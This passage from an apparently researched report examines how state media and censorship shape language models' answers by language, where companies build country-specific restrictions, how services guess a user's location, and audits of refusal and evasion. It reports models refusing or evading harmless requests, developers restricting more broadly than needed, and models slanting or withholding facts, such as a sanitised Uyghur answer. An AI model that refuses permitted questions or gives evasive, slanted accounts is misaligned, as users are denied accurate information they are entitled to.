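These limits probably matter most for the information that is easiest to censor. English newspapers and encyclopedias have covered the Tiananmen killings of 1989 at length, so a model can probably describe them in Chinese. A provincial corruption case or a little-known prisoner may have only a few dozen mentions in English. If censors have also removed the local reports, the model has little to learn from in any language.

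Censors would have to delete more than the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, though. When Oji and colleagues deleted only those sentences, accuracy fell no further than 40.0%. They suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighboring sentences.

### Local text after censorship

When most speakers of a language live under one government that restricts information, the text in that language is one-sided before any AI company collects it. Censorship removes criticism, and the government adds its own material, which is plentiful and usually free to read.

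*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that Russian web pages about same-sex relationships mostly reflect the state's view because the law suppresses other views. The developers therefore filter Russian text more strictly than text in other languages. They also mention the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into AI training data than to reach human readers.

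To find out how common such material is, Li and colleagues searched FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart for the websites of state media. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries. Some smaller languages depend on these outlets for a large part of their text:

| Language | Web pages that come from state media | Share of those from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
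| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

Public broadcasters can be editorially independent, so a high share of state media is not in itself a sign of propaganda, as the Norwegian figure shows. The "controlled" label also needs care, because since 2025 it has covered the American government's Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, neither of which follows the Chinese government's position on the Uyghurs.

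Official accounts also reach models in English. Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, or from 33% to 82% under an older classification. The last jump came mainly from a drop in pages from independent broadcasters, many of which stopped letting web crawlers copy their sites. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, but on some subjects one government can publish far more than its opponents. The English articles that Li and colleagues compared included 215,984 from Russian state outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles say that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian articles say that Russia annexed it.

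Chatbots can also retrieve such articles from the web. Li and colleagues asked four older models, in several languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media was supplied. The shift was greatest when the articles were in English, so using English sources does not by itself keep official accounts out of a chatbot's answers.

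### Tracing the effect in China

State media websites supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, but this figure excludes copies of their text on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for the text itself and then traced its influence through six studies.

The researchers began with two collections of state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they searched for long stretches of wording from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection with about 190 million Chinese documents. They found matches in more than 3.1 million of those documents, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times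 the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

The rate was much higher for political subjects. Between 3.28% and 23.98% of the documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while the rate for documents about soccer or the weather was close to the average. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most were pages that included a copied or standardized passage among other material, rather than full reprints.

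Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data very probably included such text, although this doesn't show that it affected the opinions they express.

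The third study tested that by experiment. The researchers took Llama 2 13b, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and trained separate versions further on three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics, and ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each version about China's leaders and institutions, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favorable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time.

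The original model answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was not an autocracy but a democratic country. The version trained on the same number of ordinary Chinese web pages still answered that China was autocratic.

All three kinds of text made answers more favorable overall, but scripted news had the strongest effect, so exposure to Chinese writing alone cannot explain the whole effect. The effect also spread to other languages. It was large in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. English answers also changed somewhat. A model can therefore carry the official account from one language to another, just as it can carry restricted facts.

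The experiment establishes cause and effect only for a small and now old model, although the researchers repeated it with Llama 3.1. The scripted articles were also the last Chinese text the model was trained on, and later text tends to have a stronger effect. A commercial model trained on the same articles among trillions of other words may change less.

For the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language to hide which prompt had produced each. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When an AI model was the judge, the figure was higher for bigger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o compared with 72.6% for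 GPT-3.5. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese than in English.

The fifth study found the same tendency with questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In both studies the researchers changed the prompt language and kept the question the same, so they have good experimental evidence that language changes the answer, but not of why. People who write in Chinese may simply hold a better opinion of China, on average, than people who write in English.

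The sixth study compared 37 countries, including Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the local language was more favorable to that country than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favorable or the local one was more critical.

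This last result is a correlation, and countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways, including how much text their languages have online. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that models are just more flattering in those languages. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China instead.

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six results. The argument is strong for China, where they found the text in training data and showed by experiment how it can affect a model. They did not search the training data for the other countries. Li and colleagues' figures for Kazakh make the same explanation plausible for Kazakhstan, one of the 37 countries.

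### Newer models

Most of the commercial models in the paper were outdated when it appeared. The researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with then-current models and published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds that answers in the local language are more favorable where the press is less free.

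Newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Part of that increase may come from a change in the test, because only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment. The two comparisons of favorability leave out every question that a model refused in either language. In *Model Audit*, this removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results cover only the questions that each model answered in both languages.

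DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China differed only slightly between Chinese and English, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. For example, it described China's political system in English as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan. In this case the developer's home country seems to matter more than the prompt language, and restrictions added after pretraining may contribute.

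### One language in two scripts

A question translated between Chinese and English may not mean quite the same thing, which weakens comparisons between the two languages. Two earlier studies avoided this problem by comparing simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, with the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The same sentence can have identical words and grammar in both scripts, but a model receives different tokens.

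Ahmed and Knockel, in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), first checked whether censored text reaches training data. They searched Common Crawl, the web archive from which CulturaX and many other training collections derive, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, and found pages from 325. They also tried a few questions, and answers in simplified characters tended to gloss over human rights abuses that answers in traditional characters described at length.

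In a larger 2025 study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked seven American models to "tell me about" censored terms, political prisoners and other sensitive subjects, with harmless nouns as a control. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, it described their farming, music and festivals and ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people. In traditional characters, it described mass detention, forced indoctrination and genocide. The reply in simplified characters was evasive, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it to be.

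The overall results were less clear than that example. The researchers built a classifier from Baidu's censored encyclopedia and the Chinese Wikipedia to judge which one a text resembled more. For four of the seven models, it rated significantly more answers as censored in simplified characters than in traditional ones. It did the reverse for the two Claude models. A few models also differed between the scripts on harmless nouns, so ordinary differences in how people write in each script may explain part of the gap.

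Traditional Chinese is not a clean baseline either. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, scripted news in simplified characters also changed answers in traditional characters. If commercial models behave the same way, comparing the two scripts will understate the effect of state media.

Ahmed and colleagues also wrote prompts in English and asked for the reply in Chinese. This reduced the bias in most models but did not remove it, which suggests that the language of the answer matters as well as the language of the question. They conclude that a user's language, not their location, predicts how closely an answer resembles censored text. But their tests varied only the language, so the results support the claim about language and don't show whether location has an effect.

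### What this means for access

A model can give users facts that their government suppresses and still repeat the government's account of itself in the same answer. A Chinese speaker who asks about a famous event will probably get facts that Chinese websites are not allowed to publish, because English sources cover the event so widely. Even if the reply includes every important fact, it may be more favorable to the government than an English reply would be, for example by making excuses for those responsible. Waight and colleagues measured how favorable answers were, not whether facts were missing.

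Uyghur speakers are worse off because their language has far less text online, and state outlets wrote more than a sixth of what the crawlers collected. Little information is likely to arrive from English about local subjects that the foreign press rarely covers. People who read English can ask a question in both languages and compare the answers, but those who depend most on local-language text often cannot.

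Official text can also be useful. Vaccine schedules differ from country to country, and in a smaller study of them, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health information in a country's own language also shapes answers. A parent in Hanoi needs the Vietnamese schedule, and a developer who filtered all government text out of the training data might remove it.

A company could have its chatbot translate each question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the difference between languages but leave the official text in the training data. Users could also miss facts recorded mainly in the local language, such as those in the case reports of Thai Lawyers for Human Rights.

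## Where a restriction can be built in, and how a service decides which country's rules apply

State media can bias a model's answers without any decision by the company that trained it. When a company decides to restrict an answer, it can do so at six layers of the service, and the layer it chooses determines who is affected. For example, a rule on the company's own servers can apply only in Thailand, while a rule trained into the model applies everywhere the model is used.

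| Layer | What the user sees | Can the company limit it to one country? | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service availability | No app, no account or an error page | Yes, but only for all subjects at once | No |
| Training data | A vague answer, a wrong one or none | No | Yes |
| Post-training | A refusal or an evasive answer | Only if the service tells the model where the user is | Yes |
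| System prompt | A refusal, an evasive answer or a restriction notice | Yes | No |
| Input and output filters | A fixed message, or an answer that disappears | Yes | No |
| Web retrieval index | An answer that lacks some sources | Yes | No |

Every "yes" in the third column assumes that the service knows which country the user is in.

### From the whole service to the model

A company can control where its service is available by keeping a list of supported countries and checking it when someone signs up, pays, downloads the app or connects. Users can tell that something is blocked, but the block covers unrestricted topics as well as restricted ones. A student in Tehran, for example, can't ask about the January protests or get help with calculus.

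A developer restricts training data by leaving documents out, as China's national standard requires for sources with too much illegal content. The developer can hardly limit the effect to one country, because it normally trains one model for all countries. Deleting Thai documents about the monarchy would affect Thai speakers in Melbourne as well as Bangkok, and the model might still learn some of the facts from English documents. Adding the missing information later takes more training. Leaving documents out also makes the model less useful to people trying to avoid legal trouble, since they can't use a model that wasn't trained on the criticisms to find out which ones courts have punished.

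In post-training, a model learns to refuse from examples rather than a written rule, and it may refuse more widely than the developer intended. It also has no information about the user's location unless the service adds it to the conversation. So by default, a restriction learned at this stage depends on the language or subject of the question. Someone in Oslo who asks about the Thai king may get a refusal meant for users in Thailand.

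Other businesses that build on the model inherit such restrictions and, the Oversight Board notes, may find them hard to override. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts that developers will restrict too much. A developer risks a penalty for letting prohibited content through but usually not for refusing harmless requests, so a broad restriction is less risky than a precise one.

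Liu and colleagues tested ten models but could not distinguish restrictions in the weights from those in the surrounding software. Some of the political refusals they found also occurred in open-weight models, which suggests that at least part of the restriction is in the weights.

A system prompt is much easier to adapt, because the company can insert a different paragraph for each country. That paragraph can also tell the model to disclose what it leaves out. But the model has to interpret the instruction, and may do so inconsistently. If the prompt forbids insulting the monarchy, for example, the model may treat a list of other people's criticisms as an insult in one conversation but not in another.

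### An answer that disappears

Users can sometimes see an output filter remove an answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes the group's tests of three Chinese chatbots. When the testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, the names of several scientists appeared, followed by the letters "Liu", and then the whole answer vanished. The next name was evidently Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the peace prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. A comparison of the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin disappeared in the same way.

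A separate filter was probably checking the answer as it appeared. Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still generating it. The filter checks the growing text against a list of terms or with a classifier, and when it finds a match, the service removes everything already on the screen. The model itself had therefore begun to give the name. If DeepSeek had held the answer back until the check was complete, the testers would have seen only a refusal and could not have told whether it came from a filter or from post-training.

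The deletion also removed the scientists' names, which nobody had any reason to censor. RSF had set its test accounts to New York, so DeepSeek did not limit the filter to accounts in China. The language of the question probably did not trigger the filter either, since questions in English, French and Japanese brought almost the same results as questions in Chinese.

An input filter stops a question before it reaches the model. When RSF asked directly about Liu's life, none of the three chatbots gave any information, and the stock reply was a suggestion to change the subject. An input filter could have produced that reply, but so could post-training. Lipphardt and colleagues found that restricted replies were on average about half as long as other replies and arrived sooner, which they interpret as a sign of early filtering. But short replies take less time to generate anyway, so their speed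 doesn't show where the restriction was built in.

Filters can give more information than DeepSeek's does. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a filter called BabelGuard. Its larger version takes a set of rules along with the text to be checked, and outputs whether the text is unsafe in general, whether it breaks any of the rules, which ones, and why. A company could give it Turkish rules for users in Turkey and German rules for users in Germany without retraining it. The company could also name the broken rule in a restriction notice, which it couldn't do with the Thai filter in *Typhoon 2* because that filter outputs only a label.

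Restrictions on web retrieval limit which sources a chatbot can find. A company can exclude sites from the index its chatbot searches, or use a search provider that hides some results in some countries. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that Google's national versions draw on a common index but may show different links. A chatbot that relies on filtered results produces a fluent answer with no visible gap. Retrieval can also supply facts that the developer left out of the training data. A downloaded model comes without an index, so whoever runs it decides what it can search.

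### Guessing the user's country

Services most often judge a user's location by IP address, because every connection has one and commercial databases match addresses to countries. This method misplaces VPN users and employees whose company routes all its traffic through a foreign head office. It can also misplace travellers using mobile roaming, who often keep an address from their home country. When a chatbot runs inside another company's product, the model's developer may see only the address of that company's server. If a writing app hosted in Virginia had thousands of users in Vietnam, they would all appear to be in the United States.

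Google used to redirect people who went to google.com according to their IP address, but they could switch to another country's domain. During the CNIL case, Google told the court that it now used people's detected location to decide which national version they saw, whatever domain they typed in.

The country linked to an account or payment method is more stable. It doesn't change when someone goes on holiday, but it may not change when they emigrate. A Turkish student in Berlin may keep a Turkish bank card for years, and someone who uses a free chatbot may never enter a card. A device's region setting is weaker evidence still, because it mainly controls things like date formats and currency, and many people leave it as it was when they got the phone.

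A service can also ask users where they are. The online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts blocked visitors from the Netherlands, where parts of the text are still in copyright. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, it also required visitors to declare that they were in a country where the copyright had expired. A stated location lets people correct a wrong guess, but the service can't verify it, and someone who fears the police has good reason to withhold it. A location mentioned in a prompt is even less reliable, since a user who writes "I live in Riyadh" may be drafting a short story.

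A service can always see what language a prompt is in, but the language often doesn't identify a country. An Arabic question could come from Morocco, Lebanon or Saudi Arabia, whose laws on religion differ greatly. Models still seem to treat language as a clue. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as taxes, labor protections and freedom of expression. When an instruction required a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules, and the tendency appeared in all seven models.

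These results show how easily a service could pick the wrong country's law. The prompts asked for ordinary legal information, so the results aren't evidence that models also apply a country's censorship when they detect its language. Wang and Suresh advise against choosing a jurisdiction by language alone. They recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers.

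### A worked example

In an invented example, country A restricts a certain subject, and 90 of its residents ask a chatbot about it, 70 in language L and 20 in English. Another 30 people, who live abroad and are outside A's jurisdiction, also ask in L. The service can detect each person's language and apparent location, but 15 of the residents, 10 of whom write in L, appear to be abroad. None of the 30 people abroad appears to be in A.

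| The service restricts | People restricted | Restricted wrongly | Residents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who writes in L | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Anyone who appears to be in A | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| Only people who meet both conditions | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Anyone who meets either condition | 115 | 30 | 5 |
| Everyone | 120 | 30 | 0 |

The language rule withholds the answer from 30 people whom A's law doesn't bind, more than the location rule does, and it also misses more residents. The last row corresponds to a restriction trained into the model for all users. It understates the harm because such a restriction would also affect people who ask in every other language.

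The advantage of the location rule depends partly on how many residents appear to be abroad. If 45 of the 90 did, the rule would miss more than twice as many residents as the language rule, though it would still restrict nobody wrongly. The government of A would count a missed resident as a failure, but that resident has received the information they asked for.

A service can use the same signals to decide who sees a warning about A's law. If it mistakenly warns the 30 people abroad, they lose only a few seconds, whereas a mistaken restriction would deny them an answer. A resident who misses the warning could go to prison for repeating what they read. A company could therefore warn anyone who meets either condition and restrict answers, if at all, only for people who appear to be in A.

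### Teaching a model the rules

Knowing the user's country is little help if the model doesn't know that country's laws or doesn't apply them. In *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test both abilities across many countries. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo list 100 laws and customs for each of the 50 most populous countries, then had AI models (including GPT-4-turbo itself) and human annotators check them. From this list they produced 2,342 test questions about laws, such as the minimum drinking age, and customs, such as the offence caused by giving someone a green hat in China.

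If a situation broke a rule in a named place, the model was supposed to point that out. If no place was named, it was supposed to list places where the situation might cause trouble. If nothing was wrong, it was supposed to answer without a warning. It was also supposed to decline questions that compared legal or cultural systems or imposed one group's rules on another, so it might have to refuse a law student who asks whether Thailand or Spain punishes insults to its king more harshly.

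GPT-4-turbo had written the rules, but on average its answers mentioned only 38.0% of the relevant ones. A system prompt with explicit guidance on regional differences raised this to 42.0%, and supplying the correct rules raised it to 50.7%. The model evidently had trouble both recalling and applying rules, so a system prompt may not be enough for a company to enforce a country's law.

Yin and colleagues then trained a small open model on 45,746 pairs of good and bad replies. Some of the bad replies cited the right rule but responded in the wrong way, such as by giving no warning, and others cited the wrong rule. The trained model mentioned 52.1% of the relevant rules and chose the right kind of response in 47.3% of cases, compared with 28.5% for GPT-4-turbo. But an automatic check found online support for only 62.8% of the rules it cited, so many of its warnings may have referred to laws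 or customs that don't exist. The training questions came from the same process as the test questions, which probably helped the trained model. All these models are now old.

Newer models have the same difficulty with rules that are not the main subject of a request. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains scenarios for ten countries, written in one local language per country, with a sensitive detail hidden in a larger task. One category, "Legal Landmines", includes lèse-majesté, blasphemy and rules on online speech. Across all categories, ten leading models recognized 83.2% of the sensitive points when asked about them directly, but 49.9% when the points were hidden in a larger task.

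The average score was 69.5% for the United States and 37.7% for India. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of such a gap comes from the country and how much from the language, because they tested India only in Hindi. Most of the 27 models they tested that were built for a particular country scored below 15%. A model passes this test by pointing out the problem, so even a full answer can earn full marks if it includes a legal warning.

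*AdaCultureSafe* (2026), which covers 22 countries, finds no significant correlation between models' knowledge of a culture and how well they avoid offending people from it. Adding more facts about Thailand to the training data may therefore not be enough to keep a model from offending Thai people.

Other successors start from legal texts. Zhao and colleagues had a language model extract rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, then generate about 51,000 examples of text that follows or breaks them. Five models labelled the examples, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. Human annotators and models could both see the rule, but the annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average.

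Several tests draw mainly on the rules of a single country or region. *SafeLawBench* (2025) relies heavily on the laws of mainland China and Hong Kong, and *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) uses 2,303 questions to test whether models follow China's content rules. *ABench* (2026), another regional test, cautions that its scores apply only to the regulations and culture it was designed for. A company could easily present a high score as proof of general safety, but a model that scores well on China's content rules may be a poor choice for a reader in Taipei.

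*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is a test that combines rules from several governments and adds new clauses automatically as they are published. Of its 31 clauses, 17 come from the United States and six from the Cyberspace Administration of China. Combining rules does little harm if every government would accept them, as with a ban on fraud. But if a future clause prohibited criticism of a ruler, a developer training for the highest overall score would have a reason to enforce it on users everywhere.

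### How far courts let a national restriction reach

Courts faced the question of territorial reach before chatbots were common, mostly in cases about search engines and social networks. *Google v CNIL* concerned the European right to have certain links removed from search results for one's own name. In 2015 the CNIL, the French data protection authority, ordered Google to apply such removals to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed the links only from its European versions. It later offered to hide them from anyone whose IP address was in the same country as the person concerned, but the CNIL considered this insufficient and fined it €100,000.

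The court ruled that EU law required removal throughout the Union but not beyond it, because many other countries don't recognize the right or balance it differently against freedom of information. Within the Union, Google had to prevent people from reaching the links or at least "seriously discourage" them. But the court accepted that EU legislators could require worldwide removal, and it left national authorities free to order it in individual cases after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

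In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), a judge of the Federal Court of Australia went further in rejecting worldwide removal. The case arose from a video of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. Australia's online safety regulator told X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X hid them from Australian IP addresses, but the regulator wanted them removed for everyone, because many people in Australia connect through VPNs.

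Justice Kennett agreed with the regulator that the law protected people physically in Australia, whatever their IP address, so X's block did not reach all of them. But the law required only "reasonable steps", and he found a powerful argument that worldwide removal went beyond this, since it would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see. He refused to extend a temporary order against X. The Conversation reported that the regulator then dropped the case, so the court never made a final ruling on the point.

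The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026) summarizes its July judgment on the Anne Frank manuscripts. The court held that geo-blocking can count as effective if it is state of the art, even though a VPN can defeat it. If a block is not effective, the publisher, not the VPN provider, is responsible. By this reasoning, the 15 residents the location rule misses in the worked example would not by themselves make the rule inadequate.

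None of these cases concerned political information, and the rulings don't bind courts in Bangkok or Beijing. The Australian reasoning also gives little protection to users in restrictive countries. Justice Kennett wrote that what X may show people in a country is ordinarily a matter for that country's government. Under that reasoning, Thai law would govern what a chatbot may tell a user in Bangkok, but not a user in Melbourne.

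The rulings weaken one possible excuse for restricting people everywhere, that a location rule is too easy to get around to satisfy the law. The Oversight Board describes geo-blocking as a less restrictive way to comply with national laws that conflict with human rights standards, because the content stays available elsewhere. A chatbot company can do something similar with country-specific system prompts, filters and search results. If it builds the restriction into the model's weights instead, it applies one country's law to people in every other country, which neither the European nor the Australian court required.

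## Whether the answer changes with the user's language and location

A service can detect a user's prompt language and location without using either to decide what to restrict. Researchers can test whether it uses one of them by changing that one and keeping the question and the model the same. Many have varied the language, which requires only a translation, but few have varied the location, because that requires a connection in each country and some companies reject connections from the countries of most interest.

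### An audit from 12 countries

Lipphardt and colleagues varied both language and location in an audit published in February 2026. They collected 1,118 statements and questions likely to make a model cautious, prepared them in 13 languages with translation software, and had native speakers check the results. They tested 15 models. They reached eight of these on the companies' servers through VPN connections in 12 countries, including Germany, Russia, Iran and China, and ran the other seven, all open-weight, on their own machines. They tested DeepSeek V3 both ways. The audit covers more than 700,000 replies.

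The researchers took samples because sending every item in every language from every country would have cost about ten times as much. For each country's items on a given subject, they sent ten in every language from every country and randomly chose up to ten more. They usually sent an item to a model only once in each language and location.

About half the items concerned politics and a fifth religion. The rest were hate speech, questions about sex, and dangerous or cruel requests, such as how to build a bomb. Many items were assertions, such as the claim that China had deteriorated since a named vice premier took office. On average, the models refused or evaded 17.1% of the political items and 13.3% of the religious ones, but 42.5% of those about sex and 52.8% of the hate speech. The overall rate of refusal and evasion for a language or country therefore depends heavily on how models handle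 sex and hate speech, as well as politics.

### What the audit counted as evasive

Three AI models judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the majority decided. Their average refusal rates differed by less than three percentage points. Evasive answers were much harder to identify. Two AI judges found them in about 16% of replies, while a classifier the researchers trained for the purpose found them in 54%.

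The researchers trust the classifier more. It reached 98.7% accuracy on test data, and two people who reviewed more than 12,000 classifications judged it accurate in 91% of cases. But much of its training data consisted of ChatGPT's replies to 102 provocative prompts and 102 harmless ones, such as a remark about sunny weather. The replies to the provocative prompts apparently all counted as evasive, so a classifier could do well on such data partly by recognizing sensitive subjects. It must have learned more than that, because it flagged as evasive only 13% of replies from WizardLM, an uncensored model, to the same provocative prompts.

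The audit's definition of an evasive answer is a bigger problem. It includes replies that withhold nothing, so the rate of evasive answers does not measure how often models withhold information. When the researchers sent Gemini 2.0 Flash the statement that gay people are a burden to society, it replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why. The user had not asked for anything, so Gemini had not withheld anything. The AI judges did not label the reply evasive, but the classifier did, and the researchers agree with the classifier because the model did not engage with the user's view. The same category includes a reply that did keep facts from the user, in which Qwen 3 repeated the Chinese government's denial that Xinjiang ever had "re-education camps".

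AI judges can disagree even about open refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* used three judges to sort replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures. Each judge agreed with the majority at least 95% of the time for a small Llama model, but only 78% to 86% of the time for OLMo 7B, another small model. An apparent difference between two models may therefore partly reflect how easy their replies are to classify.

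### Results by language

Lipphardt and colleagues found the highest overall rate of restriction for Zulu prompts and the lowest for Portuguese.

| Prompt language | Refusals | Evasive answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Portuguese | 6.6% | 15.8% | 22.4% |

The Zulu result probably has little to do with censorship, because most Zulu speakers live in South Africa, which Freedom House rates as free online. The researchers suspect that models were trained on too little Zulu text to identify what is offensive and therefore respond cautiously. They also suggest that software may split harmless Zulu words into tokens that resemble forbidden ones, but they tested neither idea.

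Models answered Russian prompts evasively about 15.4% of the time, slightly less often than Portuguese ones. If models avoided whatever a language's main country restricts, they should have been evasive much more often in Russian than in Portuguese.

The researchers link the many refusals in German to Germany's strict content rules. But the German figure is an average over all 12 locations, and it includes models run on the researchers' own machines, where no company could apply country-specific rules. If German law did cause the refusals, it must have influenced the models through their training.

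The paper's abstract uses the difference in evasive answers between German and Zulu as an example of variation across locations. That difference is between prompt languages, so it would not show that a Zulu speaker gets different answers in Durban and Berlin.

### Results by location

Through the Russian connection, the models restricted 33.0% of replies, compared with an average of 29.8% across all locations. Russia's rate was significantly higher than that of every other country except Cuba and Iran. However, the models that answered were not the same everywhere:

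| Connection from | Hosted models that answered |
|---|---|
| Cuba or Iran | DeepSeek |
| Russia | DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 |
| China | DeepSeek, two Gemini models |
| Any of the other eight countries | All eight |

Claude 3.5 Haiku was the strictest model in the audit, restricting 38.4% of its replies. GPT-4.1 was the least strict, at 20.6%, and did not answer from Russia. Its absence alone could raise the Russian average. For example, if one model restricts 40% of replies and another restricts 20%, regardless of the user's location, the average is 30% in a country where both are available and 40% where only the stricter one is.

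The topics of the restricted replies don't match what Russian law restricts either. Models restricted political items about 15% less than average through the Russian connection, and most through the German and Brazilian connections, at 38% and 34% above average.

Comparing the same model across locations removes the problem of availability. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted more than 50% of its replies about German politics through a connection in India, about 35% in Germany and about 29% in Brazil. The researchers calculate that a gap as large as that between India and Brazil would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

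That calculation may understate the role of chance. Each figure is based on roughly 250 replies, from about 20 items in a dozen or so languages. If all the replies were independent, chance would typically shift the gap between two countries by about four points. But a model that avoids an item in Hindi is likely to avoid it in Turkish too. If the model always treated every translation of an item the same way, the typical shift would be about 15 points. Up to half the items were also drawn at random, so they may have differed between the two countries. The example was one of the most extreme among many comparisons. It is also hard to think of an Indian rule that would make Gemini more careful about German politics in India than in Germany.

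The audit could also have missed rules that companies apply to particular countries. A VPN changes a user's apparent location but not the country of their account. The researchers also used the companies' APIs, which are connections for software developers, and a company might apply such rules only in its consumer app. For Qwen 2.5, which ran on the researchers' own machines, putting a location in the prompt did not significantly change how often the model restricted information.

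DeepSeek offers a clearer comparison, though the paper's accounts of the result conflict. According to the abstract and conclusion, DeepSeek restricts more when it runs locally. In the detailed results, however, the hosted version gave evasive answers more often than the local one (26.8% compared with 23.2%). The hosted version was also much stricter on items about religion in China (41% compared with 24%), so the detailed results are probably right. An extra filter or system prompt on DeepSeek's servers would explain the difference.

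The hosted models in the audit date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. For that period, the audit is good evidence that companies blocked whole countries, but weak evidence that any model adjusted its answers to the user's location.

### The developer's country and the prompt language

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared the effects of the prompt language and the developer's home country, but not the user's location. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asking the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organization. The subjects came from censored social media posts, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu put the full set to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100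 separate conversations for nearly every model, which makes their estimates much steadier than those of an audit that asks once.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Refusals were less common in English, but language made much less difference than the developer's country. Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

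Researchers have taken the small difference between refusals in Chinese and English as evidence that Chinese training text can't fully explain them, since its influence should be strongest in Chinese. The argument has some force, but a model that learned caution from Chinese text might carry some of it into English, as it can with facts.

A second comparison is more persuasive. Pan and Xu marked 30 of the questions as less sensitive, including those about Xi Jinping, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and China's charity law. The Chinese models refused these much less often and came closer to the American ones. If the Chinese models were just weaker, or cautious about all Chinese topics, the gap should have remained. The pattern is consistent with companies restricting particular subjects to satisfy the government.

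Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They observed existing models at particular times and could not compare a company under the Chinese rules with the same company free of them. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect. That timing fits a regulatory cause, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may explain why it refused less.

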